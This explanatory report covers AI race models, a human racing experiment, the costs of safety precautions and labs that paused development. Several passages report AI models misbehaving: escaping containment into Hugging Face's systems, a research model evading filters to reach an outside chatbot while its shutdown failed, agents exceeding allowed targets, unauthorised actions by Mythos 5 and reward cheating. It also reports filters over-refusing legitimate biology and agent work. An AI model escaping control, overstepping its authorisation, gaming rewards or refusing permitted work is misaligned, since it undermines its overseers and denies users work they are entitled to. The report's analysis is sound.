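*Cooperating against Catastrophe* presents the second of two race models that Fudenberg and Koh published in 2026. Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety knowledge can handle. Pacing means advancing at speed g, as fast as safety knowledge does.

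A firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrink at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. A firm that paces gives up 1 − g of its speed. If the rival paces too, the firm gives up only (1 − g)(α − β) of profit growth, because its rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. If the rival races, it gives up (1 − g)α. What happens depends on how the danger of racing, which the model sums up in a single rate, compares with these two amounts:

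- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), neither firm wants to pace permanently, even if the other does.
- If it is between the two amounts, a firm paces if it expects its rival to do so and races if it expects its rival to race.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never will, so a permanent race is not an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. The level of danger from racing needed to make a firm slow down alone is therefore twice the level needed to make both firms slow down together.

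An example from the paper uses these values and a danger of 0.9. One firm is slightly ahead of its rival and exactly level with safety. It slows to the pace of safety, while the rival races until it catches up. If the rival then slows to that pace too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is about 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced from the start. The leader therefore slows down only if it expects the rival to follow.

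In both cases, the rival races while it is catching up. A careful lab that loses its lead at this stage has not necessarily failed, because the rival might be about to slow down. The leader in the paper also refuses to wait when capabilities are already far ahead of safety, since the pause would then be long and itself dangerous. A lab that wants its rivals to slow down too therefore has a better chance if it slows down early.

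### Hidden progress and distrust

Labs' internal models are ahead of their public ones, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, after a delay of L. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for the whole of L before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of L × (1 − g). The rival then races too but can't catch up.

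When the danger is between the two thresholds, this makes pacing impossible to sustain if the delay is too long. With the values above and a constant danger, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about two thirds shorter at a danger of 0.7 than at 0.9. Below the lower threshold, pacing fails however short the delay is, and above the upper one, it survives any delay.

Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. The paper suggests using outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, who work inside the companies. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access could help in this way if its rivals learn what the evaluators find and reveal their own progress too.

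More openness doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. In their example, the race is extremely dangerous and leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. If news of a stop takes two units of time on average to reach the other firm, a firm does better by stopping first when it sees at least a 17 percent chance that its rival would follow. Below about 9 percent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between these two thresholds, both may stop at the same moment, or neither may ever stop.

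When labs learn sooner whether a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes safer, but a lab also loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival stopped. Suppose each lab thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Both can stop at the start if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, each prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. Below about 0.6, stopping becomes possible again. Partial transparency could therefore be worse than very little, at least between labs that deeply distrust each other.

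### Safety that customers pay for

These models assume that the only benefit a lab gets from taking more care is a lower risk of disaster. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead studies a case in which a lab's customers are harmed by its models' mistakes and will pay more for safer models. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a client bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. This hurts the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

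One AI provider sells its model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for consumers. More safety data reduces the number of accidents, but each addition helps less than the last.

Accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it still gains from safety because a safer model is worth more to the firms and the provider gets part of that value through the fee. Its safety spending usually rises, and never falls, when accidents are more costly, when it has more customers or when it has more bargaining power.

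The provider may still spend too little. Suppose it gets half of the value it creates through bargaining, and quadrupling its general safety data only doubles the data's value to a particular firm. If the firms pay by subscription and also do their own safety training, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would pay for more data if they acted together, but each bargains separately. They make up the difference with their own training, so the final product is equally safe but costs more than necessary.

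Competition between the firms encourages safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors, so the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs take business from each other by being faster, and competition makes the outcome more dangerous. Whether competition puts a cautious lab at a disadvantage depends largely on whether customers choose a supplier for its reliability or for having the newest model.

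Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it can't show directly how rival labs would respond. In an extension with several providers, competition lowers their fees but leaves their safety spending unchanged, as long as customers find it hard to switch. In that market, a lab that takes more care doesn't lead its rivals to take more or less.

The result depends on two assumptions that favour caution. The first is that the safety tax is purely financial, so safety training doesn't delay the model or make it less useful. Tsoy also considers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, which a travel agency has little reason to pay its supplier to reduce.

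## An experiment in which people race

The race models assume that each developer works out which choice benefits it most and makes it. To see what people do, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of people play a simple AI race for money. In their July 2026 paper, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they report that players tended to match their opponent's last choice, whether risky or careful.

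### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. 340 of them finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant ran an imaginary company that raced another participant's company for "technological supremacy".

In every round, each participant chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing what the other would choose. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth and each later round it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Under this rule, a race lasts nine rounds on average.

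In each round, participants earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. Whoever had taken more steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied participants split it.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants who tied each faced a risk calculated the same way from their own choices, but a loser faced none and kept the earnings from each round.

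Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and a race lasts nine rounds. One participant always chooses Safe, and the other chooses Unsafe six times. The second wins by 12 steps to 9 and earns 117.4 units, but has a 40 percent chance of losing them all, so the expected payoff is about 70 units. The participant who always chose Safe keeps 6.6 units.

The next table gives expected earnings if each participant makes the same choice in every round.

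| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, two participants who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe. At 60 and 90 percent, two who always choose Safe earn much more. But even at 90 percent, if one participant always chooses Unsafe, the other earns slightly more by doing the same than by always choosing Safe.

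Each extra Unsafe choice is worth half a step, so the less careful participant always wins. Because the rules guarantee this, the experiment can only test how people behave when they know it, not whether caution makes a developer lose the lead.

### The planned tests

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but both groups chose it 56 percent of the time from the second round on.

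They also tested whether people who like risk in general choose Unsafe more often. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict how they raced. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found a correlation of −0.015, which is practically zero.

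After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups in a direct comparison. This is still weak evidence that people respond to the level of risk. The new group took part later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent risk group and 43 percent in the 90 percent risk group. The difference is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and risk preference and accounting for how people in a pair influence each other.

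### Matching the opponent

When the planned tests found nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. These exploratory results need more caution, since anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one (a log-odds coefficient of about 0.6). If a participant had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after an opponent's Safe choice, the chance after an Unsafe one would be about 65 percent. These figures are for participants who had just chosen Safe themselves in a roughly level race. For those who had just chosen Unsafe, the ratio was about 2.7 instead of 1.8, but this difference could be due to chance.

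The effect is smaller in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. An opponent's Unsafe choice then multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). This analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. If both members of a pair tend to choose Unsafe, one member's choices will predict the other's even if neither is reacting. Such pairs probably account for some of the larger estimate.

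The evidence that falling behind made people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In an analysis that adjusts for each participant's first-round choice, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, which is barely significant (p = 0.048). Without this adjustment, the reduction is about a fifth and not significant (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only when both participants had just chosen Safe. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

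The effect of being ahead is hard to isolate because people get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many who would have chosen it anyway. Pham and colleagues describe the same problem in races between language models. Measuring the effect of falling behind by itself would require giving randomly chosen participants a head start.

Most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained. Pham and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict each choice from the opponent's last choice, the participant's own last choice, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round. The opponent's last choice was by far the most useful predictor, but the algorithm scored only 54 percent on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 50.

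### Four strategies for the race

To explain why people might match each other, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's last choice.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent's last choice.

The researchers simulated a population whose members tend to adopt strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random. If earnings strongly influence this choice, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 percent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60 percent, and Conditionally Safe at 90 percent.

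Always Safe does badly at every level because an opponent needs only one Unsafe choice to beat it. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, an opponent who opens with Unsafe and then plays Safe wins by half a step. The risk of a setback is only 10 percent, so this opponent expects about 99 units, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout.

Conditionally Safe does well at 90 percent because the loser of the race can't suffer a setback. A player using it against Always Unsafe falls half a step behind in the first round, stays there and loses, but keeps about 17 units. Choosing Unsafe from the start would have led to a tie and an expected payoff of only 6.8 units. A real lab can't protect itself from a catastrophe by coming second, so this part of the model has little to do with AI companies.

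The model also fits the data only when earnings have little influence on which strategies people copy. With a strong influence, it predicts that people choose Unsafe 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three levels of risk, far from the observed 64, 56 and 56 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han got a closer fit by making the influence 200 times weaker. A member of the simulated population then has a 62 percent chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 units more than their own, or half the prize, compared with 50 percent if both strategies earn the same. In the fitted model, people therefore switch strategies largely at random. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the four strategies after seeing how people behaved, so the fit is not independent evidence that people use them.

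### From participants to labs

If labs behave like these participants, a lab's rivals will partly follow it when it becomes more or less careful. In the models of one lab slowing down alone, rivals could become either more or less careful, so the experiment gives some support to the more hopeful prediction. But more than half of all choices were Unsafe even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, and a participant who was more careful than their opponent lost the race even if the opponent became more careful too.

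The participants decided alone, within two minutes, and could earn a bonus of at most £5. Companies answer to investors and governments, and can keep a reputation for carelessness for years. The participants also saw their opponent's choice as soon as each round ended, while labs can hide much of what they do from their rivals.

In the experiment, the risk falls only on the person who takes it, whereas the AI disasters people worry about most would also hurt rivals and the public. It's unclear how shared risk would change the result. Some participants might have taken more care if they could have harmed somebody else, while others might have taken less if they bore only part of the loss.

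Everyone in the experiment raced against a rival, so it doesn't show that competition made people take risks. An Unsafe choice paid 1.4 units more than a Safe one in each round whatever the opponent did, and some people may have chosen it for that reason alone. Participants couldn't change teams, so the experiment also doesn't test whether caution drives researchers away.

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, have since had language models play the same game. They recruited no new people, so the study is not a replication. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Telling a model to act as a risk-loving executive instead of a risk-averse one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models' behaviour depended so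 much on their instructions that it is a poor guide to how people or companies would race.

### Earlier contests and patent races

In the economics paper *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) had two people compete by choosing between a safe and a risky strategy. How much risk people took depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two risky strategies tended to succeed or fail together. This makes sense, because a leader can protect a lead by copying the follower's gamble, but only if both gambles are likely to turn out the same way. If two labs skip the same safety test, their gambles might also succeed or fail together.

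Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests*, varied the number of players, from two to eight, and how strongly the prize depended on performance. The two factors interacted, and people took more risk when there were many rivals and small differences in performance decided who won. Small differences also decided who won in the AI race experiment, but it had only two players, so it might understate the risks people would take in a race with more companies.

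Experiments on patent races give a different result for players who fall behind. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports an experiment in which 94 people in Montreal played 470 races in pairs. In each round, they paid for 0, 1 or 2 points of research, and the first to reach 16 points won a prize. People invested most when they were level with their rival (about 1.7 points a round), somewhat less when they were ahead (1.5), and least when they were behind (about 0.9). People who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time.

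The results of such experiments vary. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues in which stronger competition made firms that were level invest more and firms that had fallen behind invest less.

The contrast with the AI race probably arises because catching up in a patent race costs money, while an Unsafe choice in the AI race game moves a company faster and earns it more in the same round. An AI lab that falls behind could in principle spend more on computing power and researchers, if it can afford to, or cut precautions, which saves money immediately. Labs that are behind and short of money therefore have the strongest reason to cut precautions, but they may also be the first to give up.

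## What precautions cost in time, computing power and usefulness

How much a lab saves by cutting precautions depends on which ones it cuts. Since 2025, labs have published figures for the extra computing power that some precautions need. An early filter increased the computing power needed to run a model by nearly 24 percent, while a newer one increases it by about 1 percent. Close monitoring of AI agents adds roughly 20 percent. Most of these figures come from the labs, and outsiders can check only some of them.

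### Filters on requests and answers

Many labs run classifiers, smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block the dangerous ones. The lab pays for the computing power the classifiers use, and customers get no answer when a classifier blocks a harmless request.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter at Anthropic. In an automated test, the company's model without the filter refused 14 percent of attempts to trick it into giving information about chemical weapons. With the filter, it refused more than 95 percent. The filter increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of requests refused on Anthropic's own app by 0.38 percentage points.

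A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed most of the extra computation. Their system first applies a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already produces that activity while writing its answer. It passes only about 5.5 percent of traffic on to a separate classifier. The table compares this system with three earlier designs. The weaknesses listed are serious ones that paid testers found while trying to break each filter.

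| Filter | Computing cost (2025 type = 100) | Weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers (2025 type) | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

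If the 2025 type of filter still added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed, the newest filter would add about 0.8 percent. That fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1 percent, which *Exstill* (2026) cites. The evidence that the newest filter is also the hardest to break is weaker, because its score is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the newest filter in the background on a month of real traffic. It would have blocked one request in 2,000 (0.05 percent), including any that were truly dangerous. They compare this with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but they measured only 0.073 percent for their own version of the 2025 filter. Most of the apparent improvement therefore doesn't come from the new design.

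### Who loses from refusals

One refusal in 2,000 requests hardly matters to most customers, but the refusals are not spread evenly. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026 with a filter that deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a weaker model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that this happened in under 5 percent of sessions, but for a biologist it happened nearly every time.

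In independent tests, counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's overall score but greatly lowered its score on science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results from the testing firm Vals AI, which scored the model in two ways. Fable 5 scored 75.14 percent on the firm's overall index when a weaker model answered the blocked questions, and 74.92 percent when every refusal counted as a failure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change in scoring lowered its score from 93.18 to 55.56 percent and its rank from second to 94th. Fable 5 also refused about 35 percent of the tasks in a test of long tasks for agents.

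These comparisons treat an unfiltered Fable 5 as the alternative. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that customers' real alternative was to have only the weaker model all the time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". If so, the broad filter made the model somewhat less useful to biologists but gave everyone else access sooner, and it let Anthropic start selling the model earlier.

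Over several weeks after the release, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. The filter still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the customers with the most to gain from a better biology model couldn't use it.

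A better safeguard can also provide the same protection with fewer mistakes. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards and counted how often each refused.

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but only about a sixth as many harmless sequences. Outside such specialised areas, mistaken refusals seem to be rare. Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on everyday topics covered by its usage policy.

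### Monitoring what agents do

Labs use filters to detect dangerous requests from users. They also monitor agents, which can run code or browse the internet, in case the model itself does something nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to produce their output. OpenAI adds that the figure varies a lot between kinds of work.

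Detectors that use little computing power check every piece of text the model produces, much as Anthropic's probe does. They pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions at greater length. The investigators probably account for most of the 20 percent.

In August 2026, the monitoring covered training and tests with tools for OpenAI's most capable models, and all tool use by its then unreleased model Astra. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing power the monitored work used, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). If that work used half, the 20 percent needed for monitoring would have been 10 percent of the total. OpenAI told reporters it would not pass the cost on to customers. When it released the model as GPT-6 Astra that September,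 it extended the monitoring to customers' tool use, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

Each check takes less computing power than it did in 2025, but labs now check much more. The total computing power a lab uses for safeguards may therefore have risen, even though each filter check now takes almost none.

### From a percentage to a cost per request

Suppose a customer sends Fable 5 a request of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gets 2,000 tokens back. Forrester lists the price as $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received, so the customer pays 10 cents for the request and 10 cents for the reply, or 20 cents in total. Suppose also that the computing power costs Anthropic 10 cents, which is an invented figure. The table shows what different overheads would cost.

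| Extra computing power | Cost per request with spare chips | Cost per request when all chips are busy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 cents | 0.2 cents |
| 20% | 2 cents | 4 cents |
| 23.7% | 2.4 cents | 4.7 cents |

A lab with spare chips pays only for the extra computing power its precautions use. When all its chips are busy, it also has to turn customers away. At an overhead of 20 percent, chips that could have handled 1.2 million requests handle only 1 million. The lab loses 200,000 sales at 20 cents each, or 4 cents for every request it still serves. This is double the cost with spare chips, because each lost sale would have brought in twice what its computing power costs.

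OpenAI was short of computing power when it extended its monitoring. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that heavy use of Astra had led the company to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so it could keep serving existing ones. During such a shortage, a lab can't sell the computing power it uses for monitoring.

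If monitoring added 20 percent to the computing power needed for everything a lab's researchers ran, the same chips could run about a sixth fewer experiments. Under Gan's assumption that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, progress would slow by about 9 percent. This hurts a lab with few chips more than a lab with plenty, which gives labs that have fallen behind another reason to skip monitoring.

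### What safety training does to a model's abilities

Labs also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests and follow its instructions. This doesn't require running a second system alongside the model, but it can make the model worse at other tasks. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. If a model scored 80 percent before and 77 percent after, the tax would be 3 points.

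Safety training can substantially reduce a model's ability to reason. *Safety Tax* (2025) took open-weight models that others had trained to reason step by step and trained them further to refuse harmful requests. Two of the models lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. A different set of training examples harmed reasoning less but also improved safety less.

The 15-point loss is a poor guide to what frontier labs lose, because the experiment added safety training at the end, after the models had learned to reason. A lab that builds its own model can work on safety from the start, beginning with the choice of data for the first stage of training, as OpenAI says it did with Astra.

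Researchers have studied this tax since 2021. Early work found that training on human feedback made models worse at tasks such as translation and reading comprehension. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several newer ways to reduce the loss. One leaves the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning unchanged. Another trains the model on examples of careful reasoning about safety written by an existing reasoning model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that such methods shrink the tax but leave a slight loss. SAVeR², a training method from November 2026, is meant to remove the loss by simultaneously rewarding the model for several things that a program can check.

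### Training that also improves the product

Some safety training makes a model more useful, such as training an agent to respect its limits. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a test of what models do when a task is very hard or impossible. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the target it was allowed to attack in 48 percent of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI uses this result to sell Astra, telling customers that they can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence.

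Astra also improved on both sides of the usual trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In other tests, Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. If the same training produces both improvements, the added safety doesn't make the model less useful on those requests.

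But these results compare two generations of models, and Astra is also more capable than Sol. They show that a lab can make its next model both safer and better, but Astra might have been better still without its safety training. To find out, OpenAI would have to test the same model before and after that training, as the academic studies do.

Safety precautions can also make a model more useful for some kinds of work and less useful for others. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 makes things up less often and flatters users less than the model before it, which customers should welcome. In tests of security-related coding, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

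### Weeks of testing before release

The best-known figures on testing time come from an April 2025 Financial Times report, which other outlets summarised. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days for its new model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week and that one current tester called the change "reckless". According to the reports, OpenAI was trying to keep pace with Google, Meta and xAI, which is the pressure the race models describe.

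Cutting testing from six months to a few days probably shortened the wait for a release by less than the full difference, because testing can overlap with training and only tests that need the finished model have to delay its release. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI states that more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o for several months before its release. They used versions from different stages of training, so OpenAI was still improving the model for at least part of that time.

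On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, which calls for stronger safeguards before release. It released Astra on 3 September. The finding delayed the release by at most 27 days, and perhaps by much less, since OpenAI hasn't said when it would otherwise have released the model.

### Staff and computing power for safety research

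Labs disclose much less about the resources they put into safety research. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety that August, but the company's announcement doesn't give the share of staff or computing power. The 5 percent of computing power in Gan's model is an assumption, so it can't show the actual share.

Any published share would depend on what a lab counts as safety research. OpenAI's work to stop its models from cheating for rewards in training, for example, could count as safety research or as product development.

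### Costs that end and costs that return

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then rebuilt much of its research infrastructure to isolate risky work from the internet and from other systems. OpenAI wrote that the rebuilding caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", on top of a two-week pause in some training. It moved safety research to the new systems first, so other research had to wait longer.

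Most of that cost was one-off, because later models can use the same systems. Labs have to redo testing and filters for every model. A probe like Anthropic's, for instance, reads the internal activity of one particular model, so the lab has to train a new probe for the next model. Paperwork may become another recurring cost. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that labs should have to document their safety evidence before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Monitoring adds a cost every time someone uses the model.

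A precaution's drawbacks can return with a new model, but they are sometimes smaller than before. Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than Fable 5, so Anthropic again gave it a filter with a wide safety margin, which blocked some harmless work. But the filter made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, because Anthropic could build on its earlier work.

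## How labs that held back have fared

Frontier labs have delayed or withheld several models since 2020, at least partly for safety reasons. Google declined to release a chatbot, then lost the early chatbot market to OpenAI. The delays of 2026 were shorter, and by early December no lab had visibly lost its place at the frontier because of them.

### Two chatbots held back before ChatGPT

Google's researchers presented a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, the following year. Managers judged that the technology did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, so Google did not turn it into a public product. Noam Shazeer, an engineer who wanted to release it, left in 2021. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google opened its competing chatbot, Bard, to the public almost four months later, on 21 March 2023.

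The months in between went badly for Google. In February 2023, its parent company Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed Bard getting a fact wrong. Google also became less careful. The New York Times reported that January that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products, and to speed up its reviews. The leader in the Armstrong model also takes less care when a rival comes close.

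Safety was only one of Google's reasons for waiting. Jeff Dean, who then led its AI research, told staff in December 2022 that mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a startup's. A chatbot could also draw people away from the search pages where Google sells advertisements. Google's delay is therefore as much an example of an established company protecting a profitable product as of a lab holding back for safety. The setback was also temporary, since Google's Gemini 4 is among the strongest public models of late 2026. Google had search income and its own chips to support its recovery, while a startup might not have recovered.

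Anthropic made a similar choice as a startup. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By holding back, Anthropic avoided starting a race between chatbots, but OpenAI started one later in 2022 anyway. Anthropic also gave up the chance to reach the general public first, though nobody can tell whether Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did.

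Both companies kept developing their models while they held them back, so they lost customers and publicity more than technical ground.

OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, a week before its planned release. It was the second postponement, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed time for more safety tests, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI pulls brakes on open weight AI model*. Extra testing makes particular sense for such a model because a lab can't take it back once people have downloaded it. The Chinese lab Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2 on the day of Altman's announcement, and OpenAI released its model 25 days later. Moonshot also has the best open-weight model of late 2026, though a 25-day delay can hardly explain that.

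### OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, so reports of "the pause" can differ in dates and length. The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It gives no exact dates but describes the pause as over, so the pause must have begun by about 4 August.

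Other restrictions lasted longer. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each project. On 18 August, many Astra projects and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, partly to test its safeguards. Some teams therefore lost more than two weeks, though others probably lost less.

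The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline, and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models.

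Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause therefore lasted at most 11 days, or about six if OpenAI stopped only when it announced the pause, around 25 September. Development of the model that escaped was delayed longer, because OpenAI abandoned that model's training run and planned a new one.

Both pauses followed security failures, so they are also evidence that too little caution can delay a lab. Better isolation before July might have prevented both. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed environments, and it fixed previously unknown flaws they found. If those repairs prevent another escape, the pause may have saved OpenAI time overall.

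At least one of OpenAI's rivals also held back while OpenAI was slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the frontier companies had all begun to talk about "pacing" and had jointly signed a letter about it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped some training, pausing work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5.

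Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Its product teams stopped developing new features, and researchers who normally worked on pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) switched to safeguards and security.

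OpenAI probably lost little ground to Anthropic, its closest competitor, by pausing in August, because Anthropic also paused. But Anthropic was responding to its own incidents, so its pause is weak evidence that one lab's restraint makes another slow down.

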